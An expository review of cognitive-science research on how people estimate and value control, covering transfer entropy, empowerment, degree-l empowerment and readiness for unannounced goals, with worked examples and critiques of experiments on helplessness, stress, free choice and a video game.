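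A prior of this kind should carry over from one task to another. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) gave participants two tasks, one framed around gains and the other around losses, and found that a single prior could explain when participants chose to act in both.

### Controllability as transfer entropy

Rewards make control hard to measure, because a person who keeps winning may feel in control for that reason alone. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, removed rewards from the task altogether. They define controllability by transfer entropy, the drop in uncertainty about the next state once the action is known:

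$$TE = H(S' \mid S) - H(S' \mid S, A)$$

Here $S$ is the current state, $A$ the action and $S'$ the next state. Suppose there are three states and three actions, and each action leads to a different state 80% of the time and to each of the other two 10% of the time. For someone who acts at random, the uncertainty about the next state is 1.58 bits before the action is known and 0.92 bits afterwards, so the transfer entropy is 0.66 bits. Now suppose the current state determines the next one with the same 80% reliability, whatever the person does. The uncertainty is then 0.92 bits whether or not the action is known, so the transfer entropy is zero. Someone who knows the rules can predict the next state equally well in both cases, but can control it only in the first.

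Transfer entropy is the mutual information between action and next state, given the current state, for the actions a person actually takes. It is therefore close to one-step effective empowerment, and both are zero for someone who always takes the same action. As Ligneul and colleagues point out, this means transfer entropy measures controllability only if the person explores.

In the explore-and-predict task, people moved among three shapes by choosing colours. Under two hidden rules, the colour mostly determined the next shape, and under two others the previous shape did. The rules changed without warning. Sometimes people had to predict which shape would follow if they chose one colour at a given shape, such as blue at the circle, and then which would follow if they chose yellow. Someone who gives different answers believes that the choice of colour affects the next shape.

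Ligneul and colleagues propose that people keep two sets of statistics. An "actor" model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and a "spectator" model predicts it from the current state alone. After each step, a running estimate $\Omega$ moves towards the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to what happened:

$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega + \eta\,\big[\,p(S' \mid S, A) - p(S' \mid S) - \Omega\,\big]$$

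where $\eta$ is a learning rate. In the controllable world above, the actor model gives the usual next state a probability of 0.8 and the spectator model gives it one third, so the difference is 0.47. In the uncontrollable world both give 0.8, and $\Omega$ drifts towards zero. Once $\Omega$ passes a threshold, the person relies mostly on the actor model to make predictions, and below it on the spectator model.

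In the behavioural experiment, with 50 people, this account correctly predicted 72.1% of the time whether a person would treat the task as controllable, compared with 66.5% for a learner that used only the actor model. The gap is modest, partly because an actor model can also learn that actions make no difference, though it does so slowly when the rules keep changing. People also slowed down after events that were surprising under either model, and each kind of surprise independently explained some of the delay.

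Another 32 people did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, correlated with the difference between the two models' errors, although only the prefrontal result held up consistently under stricter statistical tests. Changes in estimated controllability correlated with activity in a wider set of regions, including the posterior cingulate cortex and the right temporoparietal junction. In rats, Baratta and colleagues also locate the detection of control in the medial prefrontal cortex. However, the human scans show only that activity there varies with the model's quantities, whereas the rat experiments changed the activity and observed the effect.

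In a third experiment, 54 people received mild electric shocks before doing the shape task. One group could learn to avoid some of the shocks by pressing the right button, and the other received matching shocks that it could not influence. In the shape task, the second group needed more evidence before it treated the task as controllable, though it predicted about as accurately as the first (61% against 65%). Ligneul and colleagues conclude that uncontrollable stress lowers estimates of control. But the experiment had no group without shocks, so the difference could also have arisen because control over the shocks raised the first group's estimates, as Baratta and colleagues' account of the rats would suggest.

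### Reflexive and learned action

An estimate of control can also help an animal decide how to act. Animals tend to approach anything that signals reward, even when approaching is a mistake. Psychologists call this reflex Pavlovian. In one experiment, a cup of food retreated as newborn chicks advanced, so they had to walk away from it to get the food, and they struggled to learn this. Instrumental learning, by contrast, tracks how much reward each action brings. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that the brain weighs Pavlovian and instrumental learning according to which predicts reward better.

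In this model, the Pavlovian system estimates the chance of reward for each cue, $\theta_s$, and the instrumental system estimates it for each combination of cue and action, $\theta_{sa}$. After a reward, the log-odds that the environment is uncontrollable change by $\log(\theta_s/\theta_{sa})$. When there is no reward, they change by $\log[(1-\theta_s)/(1-\theta_{sa})]$. Suppose a cue leads to reward half the time overall, but the agent has learned that pressing a button leads to reward 80% of the time. A rewarded press then changes the log-odds by −0.47 and an unrewarded one by +0.92. If the 80% estimate is correct, the average change is −0.19 per press, and the agent gradually comes to rely on its instrumental system. If actions make no difference, the simpler Pavlovian estimate predicts reward just as well and needs less data, so the agent should rely on it.

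Dorfman and Gershman tested this online. People earned money 75% of the time by pressing the space bar for one coloured shape and by not pressing it for another. A third shape set the level of control. Pressing for it paid 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control condition, where neither response was better. A reflex to approach would make people do better on the shape that required pressing than on the one that required not pressing. This bias was larger under low control, both among 185 people who each saw one condition and among 129 who saw both.

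The effects were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations, and Dorfman and Gershman excluded nearly a third of their recruits for inaccurate responses. The conditions also differed in how often pressing was rewarded. They argue that more reward for pressing should have strengthened the urge to press in the high-control condition, but it was weaker there.

Later results are mixed. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, found that a brain rhythm over the frontal cortex tracked the controllability the model inferred. But *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* reports that people relied less on the Pavlovian reflex when they lost control over outcomes, contrary to the theory. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*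 criticises the measure because the model's estimate of control fluctuates considerably even when true controllability is constant.

### Control that depends on effort

All these measures treat the controllability of a situation as fixed, but people can often gain more control by investing more money, time or effort. Control that increases in this way is called elastic. A cyclist has more control over the journey time if they pedal harder, whereas someone choosing between buses gains no extra control by paying more than the fare.

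In two preregistered studies, 514 people played a treasure hunt that separates elastic control from control in general. A treasure worth 150 coins lay at one of two places, one reached by train and the other by plane. Players could walk for free, which brought them to the treasure 20% of the time, or buy up to three tickets for the right vehicle. The first ticket cost 40 coins and each additional ticket cost 20. On some planets, one ticket was usually enough to board. On others, players needed the extra tickets, and on a third kind, no number of tickets helped much.

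If a player boards with probability $p$ and walks otherwise, the chance of finding the treasure is $0.2 + 0.8p$. A first ticket is therefore worth $120p$ coins more than walking, so it is worth buying if $p$ is above one third. The two extra tickets are worth buying only if together they raise $p$ by at least another third. Players had to learn both facts about each planet over 30 trips.

Players bought tickets more often on controllable planets, and bought extra ones mainly where control was elastic. Their choices after failing with three tickets indicate how they learned. A player who kept a separate record for each number of tickets would still hope that one or two might work. Most players instead chose to walk, as would someone who understood elasticity and realised that if three tickets don't work, fewer won't either.

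Players who overestimated elasticity wasted money on extra tickets where one was enough. They also tended to report more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, more social anxiety and a weak sense of agency. The correlation between the model's settings and this profile was 0.33 across both studies. None of the players had a psychiatric diagnosis, so it is unclear how well the result applies to patients.

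### Control and later stress

The rat experiments suggest that experiencing control should also protect people against later stress. Fielder and colleagues tested this in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, using a game in which players press a key to stop a spinning wheel in the right segment. They varied how controllable the game was by changing the wheel's speed, the size of the segment and how quickly the wheel slowed down. At a given perceived difficulty, feeling 10 points more in control was associated with about 1.3 points less stress in the first study (473 people) and 3.3 points less in the second.

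The second study, with 295 people, tested cause and effect. Some played an easily controlled version of the game, while others watched pleasant, calming videos. Fielder and colleagues then told half of the participants that they would take a standard stress test, which involves speaking in front of judges, and the rest that they would do a milder stressful task. Stress rose by an average of 12.8 points among those who had played the game and 20.6 among those who had watched the videos. When people learned that they wouldn't have to do the task, stress fell by 20.0 points in the game group and 13.9 in the video group.

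This is good evidence that playing the game helped, but weaker evidence that control was the reason. Players of the easy version also won often, and success or absorption in a game might have helped too. Within the game, Fielder and colleagues found that the share of trials won did not predict stress once they accounted for felt control and difficulty. But the comparison with videos can't separate control from winning. A matched group that received the same wins whatever it did, much as the yoked dogs received the same shocks, would separate the two better.

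*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* treats how often people succeed as one component of felt control, along with having a choice and the contingency between action and outcome. On that view, even if the game worked partly through its wins, it may still have worked through a sense of control.

### One outcome or many

These experiments define control differently, and their measures can rank the same two situations in different orders. The table applies some of these measures to the warehouse, for an agent that uses both lifts equally often.

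| Measure | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency between the best lift and reaching A | 1 | 1/2 |
| Contingency between the best lift and reaching C | 0 | 1/2 |
| Entropy of the destination once the lift is known | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Transfer entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Contingency is higher in Room 1 if the parcel is in A, and higher in Room 2 if it is in C. This isn't a problem in a helplessness experiment, where only the end of the shock matters, or in the treasure hunt, where players know where the treasure is. But an agent that must choose a room before learning where the parcel is can't use either row by itself. Reliability is higher in Room 1 than in Room 2, but it would be just as high in Room 3.

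Transfer entropy can be calculated without specifying a desired outcome, and it is the same for both rooms. Like empowerment, it treats every distinguishable state as equally worth reaching. Hew and Bramley, in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, observe that in complex systems, the ability to influence an outcome often differs from how easily one can get the result one wants. Ligneul and colleagues' participants could judge their influence over the shapes correctly without having any reason to want it. To say which room is better, one has to specify which outcomes the agent might come to want and how likely it is to want each. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz do this when they reinterpret such measures as kinds of readiness.

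## Control defined as readiness for a goal not yet announced

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz consider a simple case in which an agent will at some point learn of a goal, a single state picked at random, and have one action with which to reach it. Until then, no state carries a reward or penalty. The agent knows, or at least believes it knows, where each action leads and with what probability. They ask where such an agent should wait, and define its sense of control in a state as its "degree of a priori readiness to collect rewards that have yet to be announced".

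Once the agent learns the goal, its decision is easy. It takes whichever action is most likely to lead there, and its chance of success is the reachability of the goal from its current state:

$$p_{\max}(s' \mid s) = \max_a p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The maximum applies to each destination separately, so the reachabilities from one state can add up to more than 1. From Room 1 of the warehouse, stores A and B both have a reachability of 1. The agent can't go to both, but it will only have to go to one.

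### Three ways to be prepared

Two hypothetical rooms each have eight outer squares, any of which may turn out to be the goal. Room A has four actions, and each always leads to its own square. The other four squares are out of reach. Room B also has four actions, but each leads to one of two squares with equal probability, and no two actions share a square.

Before the announcement the goal is random, so its reachability is random too. Reachability will be 1 or 0 with equal probability in Room A, and one half in Room B whatever the goal. Which room is better depends on how the agent values reachability.

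An agent that maximises expected reward cares about the average. With $N$ equally likely goals, its chance of success is

$$J(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} p_{\max}(g \mid s)$$

In Room A, four squares contribute 1 each, and in Room B, eight squares contribute one half each. Both sums are 4, so the agent succeeds 50% of the time in either room and has no reason to prefer either.

Another agent might maximise the chance of a guaranteed reward. A courier, for example, might be allowed to accept only orders she can promise to deliver. Only goals with a reachability of exactly 1 are useful to her, so she has a 50% chance of getting such an order in Room A and no chance in Room B.

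A third agent might want only some chance, however small, of reaching the goal, whatever it turns out to be. Its measure is the share of goals with a reachability above 0, so Room B scores 100% and Room A scores 50%.

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz prove that each objective favours a different feature of a state. Expected reward favours states that offer many distinct actions, the chance of a guaranteed reward favours those from which many states can be reached with certainty, and the chance of any reward favours those from which many states can possibly be reached. They treat these as three conceptions of control, and the same three factors appear in their preprint *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*.

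Ordinary risk aversion gives no reason to prefer either room, because in both the agent gets the reward half the time and nothing otherwise. Anyone who prefers one room must therefore care about when the uncertainty ends. In Room A, the agent learns whether it will succeed when the goal is announced. In Room B, its chances are still even after the announcement, and it learns the outcome only once it has acted.

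### Why average success counts actions

Expected reward favours having more actions, even though the formula for $J(s)$ adds up destinations. The probabilities of any one action's outcomes add up to 1, so each action can contribute at most 1 to the sum of reachabilities. The sum therefore can't exceed the number of actions, and it equals that number only if no two actions share a destination. It makes no difference whether an action puts all its probability on one square or spreads it over two.

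If actions overlap, the sum counts them only in part. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues give the exact formula. For each action $a$, they take the set $S^*(a)$ of destinations that $a$ is the best action for reaching, with ties going to one action only. They then measure how far $a$ differs from the other actions on those destinations:

$$\Delta(a; s) = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{a'}\; \sum_{s' \in S^*(a)} \big|\,p(s' \mid s, a) - p(s' \mid s, a')\,\big|$$

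Here $N_a$ is the number of available actions and $a'$ runs over all of them, including $a$ itself. The controllability of the state for one-step goals is

$$\mathcal{C}^*(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a \Delta(a; s)$$

In Room A, each action differs by 1 from each of the other three and by 0 from itself, so $\Delta$ is 3/4. These values sum to 3 over the four actions, and dividing by the eight goals gives a controllability of 3/8. Room B has the same controllability, because two differences of one half add up to 1.

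Controllability in this sense is how much hearing the announcement raises the agent's average success rate. An agent that ignored the announcement would still reach the goal one time in eight, whichever action it took. The success rate with the announcement is 50%, as before, so controllability is 3/8.

In Room C, the four actions share four squares arranged in a ring. Action 1 leads to square 1 or 2, action 2 to square 2 or 3, action 3 to square 3 or 4, and action 4 to square 4 or 1, always with equal probability. The four values of $\Delta$ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. They add up to 1, so controllability is 1/8 and average success is 25%. The agent's four actions are worth only as much as two that don't overlap. This number of effectively distinct actions always equals the sum of the reachabilities, or 1 plus the sum of the $\Delta$ values.

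### Where the earlier measures belong

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz argue that each earlier measure of control captures only one of the three conceptions, and not always the same one. The number of actions falls under action availability, although it also counts duplicates. Maximum outcome entropy, which they trace to Huys and Dayan, is the largest uncertainty about the next state that any way of choosing actions can produce, and it tends to grow with the number of possibly reachable states. They also point out that empowerment equals maximal transfer entropy in the one-step case. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues place empowerment under certain reachability.

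The table shows these measures for the three rooms and for a Room D, where each of four actions leads to any of the eight squares with equal probability.

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Effectively distinct actions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Certainly reachable squares | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possibly reachable squares | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
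| Maximum outcome entropy | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Average success | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Room D makes it awkward to treat possible reachability as a kind of control. The agent could end up on any of the eight squares, so possible reachability and outcome entropy are both as high as in Room B. Yet the agent's choice makes no difference, just as in Room 4 of the warehouse. Certain reachability has a milder version of the same problem, because in Room 3 it counts the one store as control even though both lifts go there. The number of effectively distinct actions avoids both problems, since it is 1 whenever the choice of action makes no difference, with or without noise.

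### Degree-ℓ empowerment

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz combine the three conceptions in a measure called degree-ℓ empowerment. To compute it, they take the reachability of each state from the current one, adjust it to emphasise either certainty or possibility, and combine the adjusted values over all potential next states. The parameter ℓ sets the strength and direction of the adjustment. The result expresses how easily, on average, the agent can move to other states.

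If ℓ is 1, the reachabilities are unchanged, and the measure ranks states by expected reward, or equivalently by the number of distinct actions. An ℓ above 1 gives uncertain destinations less weight relative to certain ones, and an ℓ below 1 gives them more. At one extreme, if every probability below 1 were reduced to 0, the measure would count only the states that can be reached with certainty. At the other, if every nonzero probability were raised to 1, it would count every state that can possibly be reached.

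The adjustment can change which room the agent prefers. Suppose a square the agent is certain to reach counts as 1 and an unreachable one counts as 0. Room A then totals 4 for any ℓ, while Room B's total depends on how much a reachability of one half counts. If an agent that favours certainty counts it as a quarter, Room B totals 2 and the agent prefers Room A. If an agent that favours possibility counts it as three quarters, Room B totals 6 and the agent prefers Room B.

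These preferences can lower the agent's success rate. If Room A had only three certainly reachable squares, its average success would be 37.5%. The agent that counts a half as a quarter would still prefer it to Room B, by 3 to 2, and its average success would be 12.5 percentage points lower than in Room B. The agent that counts a half as three quarters prefers Room B to a room with five certainly reachable squares, by 6 to 5, although that room would give it an average success of 62.5%. Under the stated assumptions, only an agent with an ℓ of 1 always waits where it will succeed most often.

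Choices of this kind also show how an agent weighs uncertainty. If it is indifferent between Room B and a room with three certainly reachable squares, it must count each 1/2 chance in Room B as 3/8, because the eight of them have to add up to 3. The theory doesn't specify ℓ for a given person, so one has to estimate it from their choices, as Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz did in an experiment with rooms like these. Describing someone who gives extra weight both to guarantees and to remote chances would require a second parameter.

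Unlike the original empowerment, degree-ℓ empowerment isn't a channel capacity and isn't measured in bits, so the relation between the two is less simple than the shared name suggests.

### Does empowerment count certainly reachable states?

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that empowerment can be understood intuitively as the number of states an agent can reach with certainty. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that empowerment is the logarithm of this number, but only for deterministic worlds. In such worlds, the three conceptions also coincide for one-step goals, because each action leads to one certain state and actions are distinct exactly when they lead to different states. Empowerment is then $\log_2(1 + N\,\mathcal{C}^*)$, so it ranks states in the same order as average success.

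The intuition fails in Room B, where the outcomes of actions are noisy. If the agent takes its four actions equally often, the entropy of its destination is 3 bits, and 1 bit remains once the action is known. Empowerment is therefore 2 bits, the same as in Room A, although the agent can reach four squares with certainty in Room A and none in Room B. The values are equal because each action in Room B leads to its own pair of squares, so the destination still identifies the action.

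Counting groups of squares only partly rescues the interpretation. In Room B, the agent can be sure of reaching any of four pairs, and in Room C either of two pairs that don't overlap, which gives the correct 1 bit. But the goal is a single square, and being sure of the right pair gets the agent there only half the time. Counting groups also fails for the two earlier actions that are 80% accurate and otherwise land on each other's target, because they have no separate groups but still carry 0.28 bits.

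A more accurate statement is that empowerment lies between two of the counts. Writing $\mathcal{E}$ for one-step empowerment, we have

$$\text{certainly reachable states} \;\le\; 2^{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \text{effectively distinct actions} \;\le\; \text{possibly reachable states}$$

The left side holds because an agent can always restrict itself to one action for each certainly reachable state, and $m$ such actions carry $\log_2 m$ bits. The right side holds because no reachability exceeds 1. For the middle, take any way of choosing actions, with probabilities $p(a)$. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

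$$I(A;S') \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid a)\,\frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{s'} p_{\max}(s')$$

The second step replaces $p(s' \mid a)$ in the fraction with its maximum over actions. The remaining terms for each $s'$ then add up to $p(s')$, which cancels.

In Room A, all four numbers are 4. In Room B, they are 0, 4, 4 and 8, so empowerment equals the number of distinct actions and differs as much as possible from the number of squares the agent can reach with certainty. For the two actions with 80% accuracy, the numbers are 0, 1.21, 1.6 and 2. Empowerment is lower than the number of distinct actions in this case because the outcomes overlap, so an observer can't always tell which action the agent took.

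Overlap can even make average success and empowerment rank two states in opposite orders. One state might offer the 80% actions, and another might offer two actions that each hit their own target half the time and otherwise land on the same third square. With eight possible goals, average success is 1.6/8, or 20%, for the first pair and 1.5/8, or 18.75%, for the second. But the second pair has more empowerment, 0.5 bits against 0.28, because its misses land on neither target and so can't be mistaken for hits.

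So it is only partly right to classify empowerment as a measure of certain reachability. Empowerment penalises unreliability more than average success does, but only when outcomes overlap. Otherwise unreliability has no effect on it, and it can't explain why anyone would prefer Room A to Room B.

### When the assumptions change

The tie between the two rooms depends on every goal being equally likely. If the goal falls among the four reachable squares of Room A with probability $q$, average success there is $q$, while in Room B it stays at one half for any distribution over the eight squares. Room A is therefore better if $q$ is above one half and worse if it is below. If an opponent picked the goal after seeing where the agent was waiting, success would be 0 in Room A and still one half in Room B. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues treat equal probabilities as the natural choice for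 an agent with no information about its task, and they extend most of their results to other distributions. But counting squares leaves out anything the agent knows about its likely tasks, and the agent should use that knowledge.

Small changes to the other assumptions can make either certainty or possibility more valuable. Suppose each attempt carries a penalty of a tenth of the reward. In Room A, the agent knows after the announcement whether it can succeed, so it tries only when it will, and its expected gain is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. In Room B it always has to try, so its expected gain is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.40$. If attempts are instead free and the agent can return to the room after a miss, success in Room B rises to 75% with two attempts and 87.5% with three, but in Room A it stays at 50%. A person who prefers one of the rooms may therefore be following a habit that works well outside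 the one-step problem.

When the agent takes more than one step, it also matters how soon it must reach the goal and whether it has to stay there. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues compare several ways of scoring success over longer horizons, all of which reduce to the same problem when there is only one step.

Knowing the dynamics is another substantial assumption. An agent that has to learn where its actions lead, and knows only that each has either one fixed outcome or two equally likely ones, needs more experience in Room B than in Room A. Trying each of the four actions once is enough to see all the reachable squares in Room A. In Room B, it takes an average of three tries per action to see both squares, or 12 tries in total.

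The counts also require a finite list of states, each of which is a possible goal. On a continuous floor, an action with smoothly spread noise has zero probability of landing on any given point, so one would have to count regions instead. Practical goals also often concern only part of the state. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a goal that specifies an agent's location but not its velocity, when the state includes both. Counting states would then count reaching the same location at two speeds as reaching two goals.

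These calculations all assume that the agent wants to reach a square, but the definition of readiness also covers avoiding punishments. If one random square is dangerous, the agent can always avoid it in Rooms A, B and C by taking an action that never leads there. In Room D it succeeds seven times in eight. Two actions with no outcome in common are enough to avoid any single dangerous square, so further actions or reachable squares don't make the agent safer.

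## Which states people choose when the task is unknown

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz first taught 71 people a game set in a virtual room of 3×3 squares. A gold coin appears on one of the eight outer squares, each equally likely, and players may be able to collect it using one of the room's actions. Some actions always end on the same square, and others may end on any of several.

The participants then made 132 choices between two rooms in which to collect gold later, enough to show every pair of the 12 rooms twice. The rooms differed in how many actions they had and how noisy the actions were. Some choices, like the one between Rooms A and B, were between certainty and possibility. Participants knew that the experimenter would then take the best action available in the room they had picked, so they had no reason to avoid a room for fear of playing it badly.

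### One number or twelve

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz compared three models of each person's choices. The first, degree-ℓ empowerment, uses a single number ℓ to set how much an uncertain square counts. The second counts only the number of actions available in a room, wherever they lead. The third gives each of the 12 rooms its own value, so it can describe any consistent ranking of the rooms but needs far more parameters.

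Degree-ℓ empowerment best explained the rankings of 50 people, the count of actions those of 17, and the general model those of only 4, so most people's rankings followed a simple pattern. Degree-ℓ empowerment had a normalised accuracy above 80% in the group of 50, but that figure excludes everyone whom another model fitted better.

Of the 50 people, 32 had an ℓ below 1, so they favoured possibility, and the other 18 had one above 1 and favoured certainty. Nobody had an ℓ of exactly 1, the value at which a person simply maximises the chance of getting the coin. The analysis could have detected such people, because it distinguished simulated people of this kind from the others.

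The 17 people outside this group seem to have chosen almost entirely by the number of actions. This rule also picks the room with the highest average success if no two actions share a square, so about a quarter of the participants may have come close to maximising success in a very crude way.

### Who prefers possibility

At the end, participants filled in two questionnaires, one about how much they think their own actions determine what happens to them (their locus of control) and one about how poorly they tolerate uncertainty. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz reduced the 32 answers to four components, the second of which had a correlation of 0.45 with the logarithm of ℓ. People who believed more strongly in their own influence tended to have a lower ℓ, meaning they favoured possibility more.

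This result is surprising, because one might expect people who like to be in charge to want guarantees. Perhaps people who trust their own influence treat an even chance as better than even, but the experiment didn't test this.

The correlation is weak evidence in any case. The component accounts for only 11% of the variation in the answers, and with about 50 people and a correlation of 0.45, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the reported p-value of 0.002 stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by four to account for the four components that might have shown a link. But Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz say the relationship needs more data.

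The preprint *An integrative framework for the human sense of control* adds a test with punishments and reports that the same measure predicts people's preferences whether they are preparing to seek rewards or avoid punishments.

### Choosing a room before the prices are known

Earlier experiments asked people to commit to a room before they knew what its outcomes would be worth. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, gave 24 students four slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Two machines gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one otherwise. The other two gave a blue token 70% of the time and a red one otherwise. In each of 36 rounds, the students chose one of two rooms, each with two machines, and played six times there. The value of the tokens changed from time to time, always after the students had chosen a room.

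Some rooms had two machines of the same kind, so it made no difference which one a student played, while others had one of each kind. Mistry and Liljeholm measure the difference between a room's two machines by instrumental divergence, the mutual information between machine and token when a student plays both machines equally often. It is 0 bits in a matched room and 0.7 bits in a mixed one. When all the machines had the same expected payout, students chose the mixed room significantly more often than chance, a large effect of about one standard deviation.

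Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that control may have intrinsic value, partly because students didn't clearly prefer a matched room even when its machines paid more on average. However, a student in a mixed room can always play the better machine. The table shows what each room is worth per play if students do this.

| Value of blue, green and red | Two green machines | Two blue machines | One of each |
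|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $2, $1 | $1.70 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| $1, $2, $3 | $2.30 | $1.60 | $2.30 |
| $2, $1, $3 | $1.60 | $2.30 | $2.30 |

The mixed room is never worse than a matched room, and it protects against a change in token values. A student who wanted only money would therefore have had reason to prefer it, although the money in this experiment was imaginary. The result is good evidence that people value readiness, but it doesn't show that they value control for its own sake. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the token values had stayed fixed.

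A second experiment, with another 24 students, added rooms in which a computer alternated between the two machines. In these rooms, a mixed room still produced more varied tokens than a matched one, but the student could no longer take advantage of the prices. Students no longer preferred the mixed room when the computer would play it and they would play the matched room themselves. They preferred playing for themselves more strongly when both rooms were mixed than when both were matched. They seem to have wanted choices that made a difference, rather than variety or choice alone. With so few students, both comparisons only just reached statistical significance.

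*Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) used a similar task to study differences between people. All 133 participants had used stimulants, opioids, sedatives or alcohol, some until recently. They made 48 choices between rooms and learned only after choosing what each colour was worth, from a loss of $2 to a gain of $3.

Participants who had abstained for at least three months preferred rooms where they could choose freely between options with different outcomes. Those who had used a substance within the last month didn't show this preference, and the contrast was clearest for stimulants. Among people who had stopped using stimulants, the model that fitted better valued free choice in proportion to how much the options differed. It scored 63.8, compared with 66.8 for a model that valued free choice alone (lower is better). Among current users, the two models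 scored almost the same.

Once they were in a controllable room, recent users came about as close as the others to the best possible earnings, so the groups apparently differed in what they wanted. It is unclear whether abstinence makes people value control again or people who value control find it easier to stop.

### Liking to choose

People often want a choice even when there is nothing to prepare for. *Choosing to choose or not* (Shoval, Karsh and Eitam, 2022) reports six experiments in which participants tried both choosing for themselves and letting a computer choose, with identical outcomes. About 83% then preferred to choose for themselves.

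Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues measured how much people will give up to choose for themselves in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023). On each trial, participants chose between a free option, where they picked one of two pictures, and a forced option, where the computer picked for them. Each picture paid out with a fixed probability that they had learned beforehand. In the first experiment, 58 people took the free option 64% of the time.

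People preferred the free option even when choosing could only lower their chance of being paid. In one condition, the computer's picture always paid, while the free option offered one picture that always paid and one that never did. People still took the free option 66% of the time, and occasionally picked the wrong picture. In a second experiment, with 36 people, the better free picture paid 75% of the time, and Munuera and colleagues increased how often the computer's picture paid. On average, people became indifferent between the two options when the computer's picture paid 88% of the time, so they were in effect giving up 13 percentage points of success to keep the choice.

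The choices of 16 of the 58 people in the first experiment instead fitted a model that gives weight to the worst possible result of choosing. These people took the free option less often as the loss from a mistake grew, even though they rarely or never made one.

Readiness for an unknown task doesn't explain these preferences, because the participants already knew the task and the free option gave them no better chance of success. In a third experiment, all the pictures now paid 75% of the time, and the computer sometimes swapped the picture a person picked for the other one. Swapping them 30% of the time reduces the information that the person's choice carries from 1 bit to 0.12 bits. Yet the preference for the free option fell by only 5.4 percentage points from 69%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. More frequent swaps did make people less likely to return to the free option after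 a forced trial.

This seems to conflict with the slot machine experiments, where people wanted a choice mainly when it affected the outcome. One possible reason is that token values changed in those experiments, so being able to switch colours was useful. In the picture task, control over which picture appeared was never worth any money. People may also carry over a habit from everyday life, where having a choice usually helps.

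### Empowerment in a video game

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for the same motive outside the laboratory. In Little Alchemy 2, players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover up to 720 things. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The data cover more than four million attempts by 29,493 players.

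Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of elements one can make by combining it with others. Combining life with clay gives a human, which leads to 83 further elements, whereas combining life with space gives an alien, which leads to one. This count is not a channel capacity, although the two are related in a world without noise. Players can't know the counts in advance, so Brändle and colleagues used neural networks to approximate what someone would guess from the meanings of the elements' names.

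They then compared each combination that a player tried with a random one that the same player could have tried. Predicted empowerment had a weight of 0.38 in explaining the choices, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had seldom used. Much of the empowerment effect was probably a preference for combinations that seemed likely to work, since a failed combination creates no element to build on. Two analyses that controlled for success still found an effect of empowerment, but with weights of only 0.08 and 0.12. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element, and less likely to do so after a string of mere successes.

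The effect depends on understanding the game. Brändle and colleagues gave 97 people a smaller version of it, and gave another 98 the same version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, so the second group had the same opportunities but could not guess where they were. The weight of empowerment was 0.30 in the first group and slightly below zero in the second.

How far this supports the readiness account depends on what the players are trying to do. If they want to discover as many elements as possible, an element with 83 descendants helps with a task they already know, and choosing it is ordinary planning. The two smaller versions even paid people for new elements. A closer test would let players build up a collection before telling them which element to make.

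### Preferring a room and feeling in control

None of these preferences is a report of feeling in control. The participants in the gold game answered questions about their general beliefs, but their choices of room don't show how much control they felt in each one. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz define the sense of control as readiness, so for them choosing the better-prepared room reveals it. In the preprint, they also claim that people feel in control when they are ready. That claim is about experience, and it could be false even if the model predicted every choice.

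Someone who only wants gold will choose a room with a good chance of gold, regardless of how they feel there. Wanting gold doesn't explain a preference between two rooms with equal chances, but a dislike of suspense might, or participants might have counted the squares marked on the screen. The experimenter was going to take the action, so participants were choosing how well equipped someone else would be to act on their behalf.

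People can also like having a choice without expecting it to help. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing among equivalent options makes people feel more likely to succeed. In the first, people either picked three lottery numbers or received three at random. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who picked rated their chance of winning at 5.49, and those who received random numbers rated it at 5.45. In the few experiments where choosing seemed to matter, some people already believed that certain options were luckier and picked those. So the people who gave up money for a choice in Munuera and colleagues' experiment may not have thought that it improved their odds.

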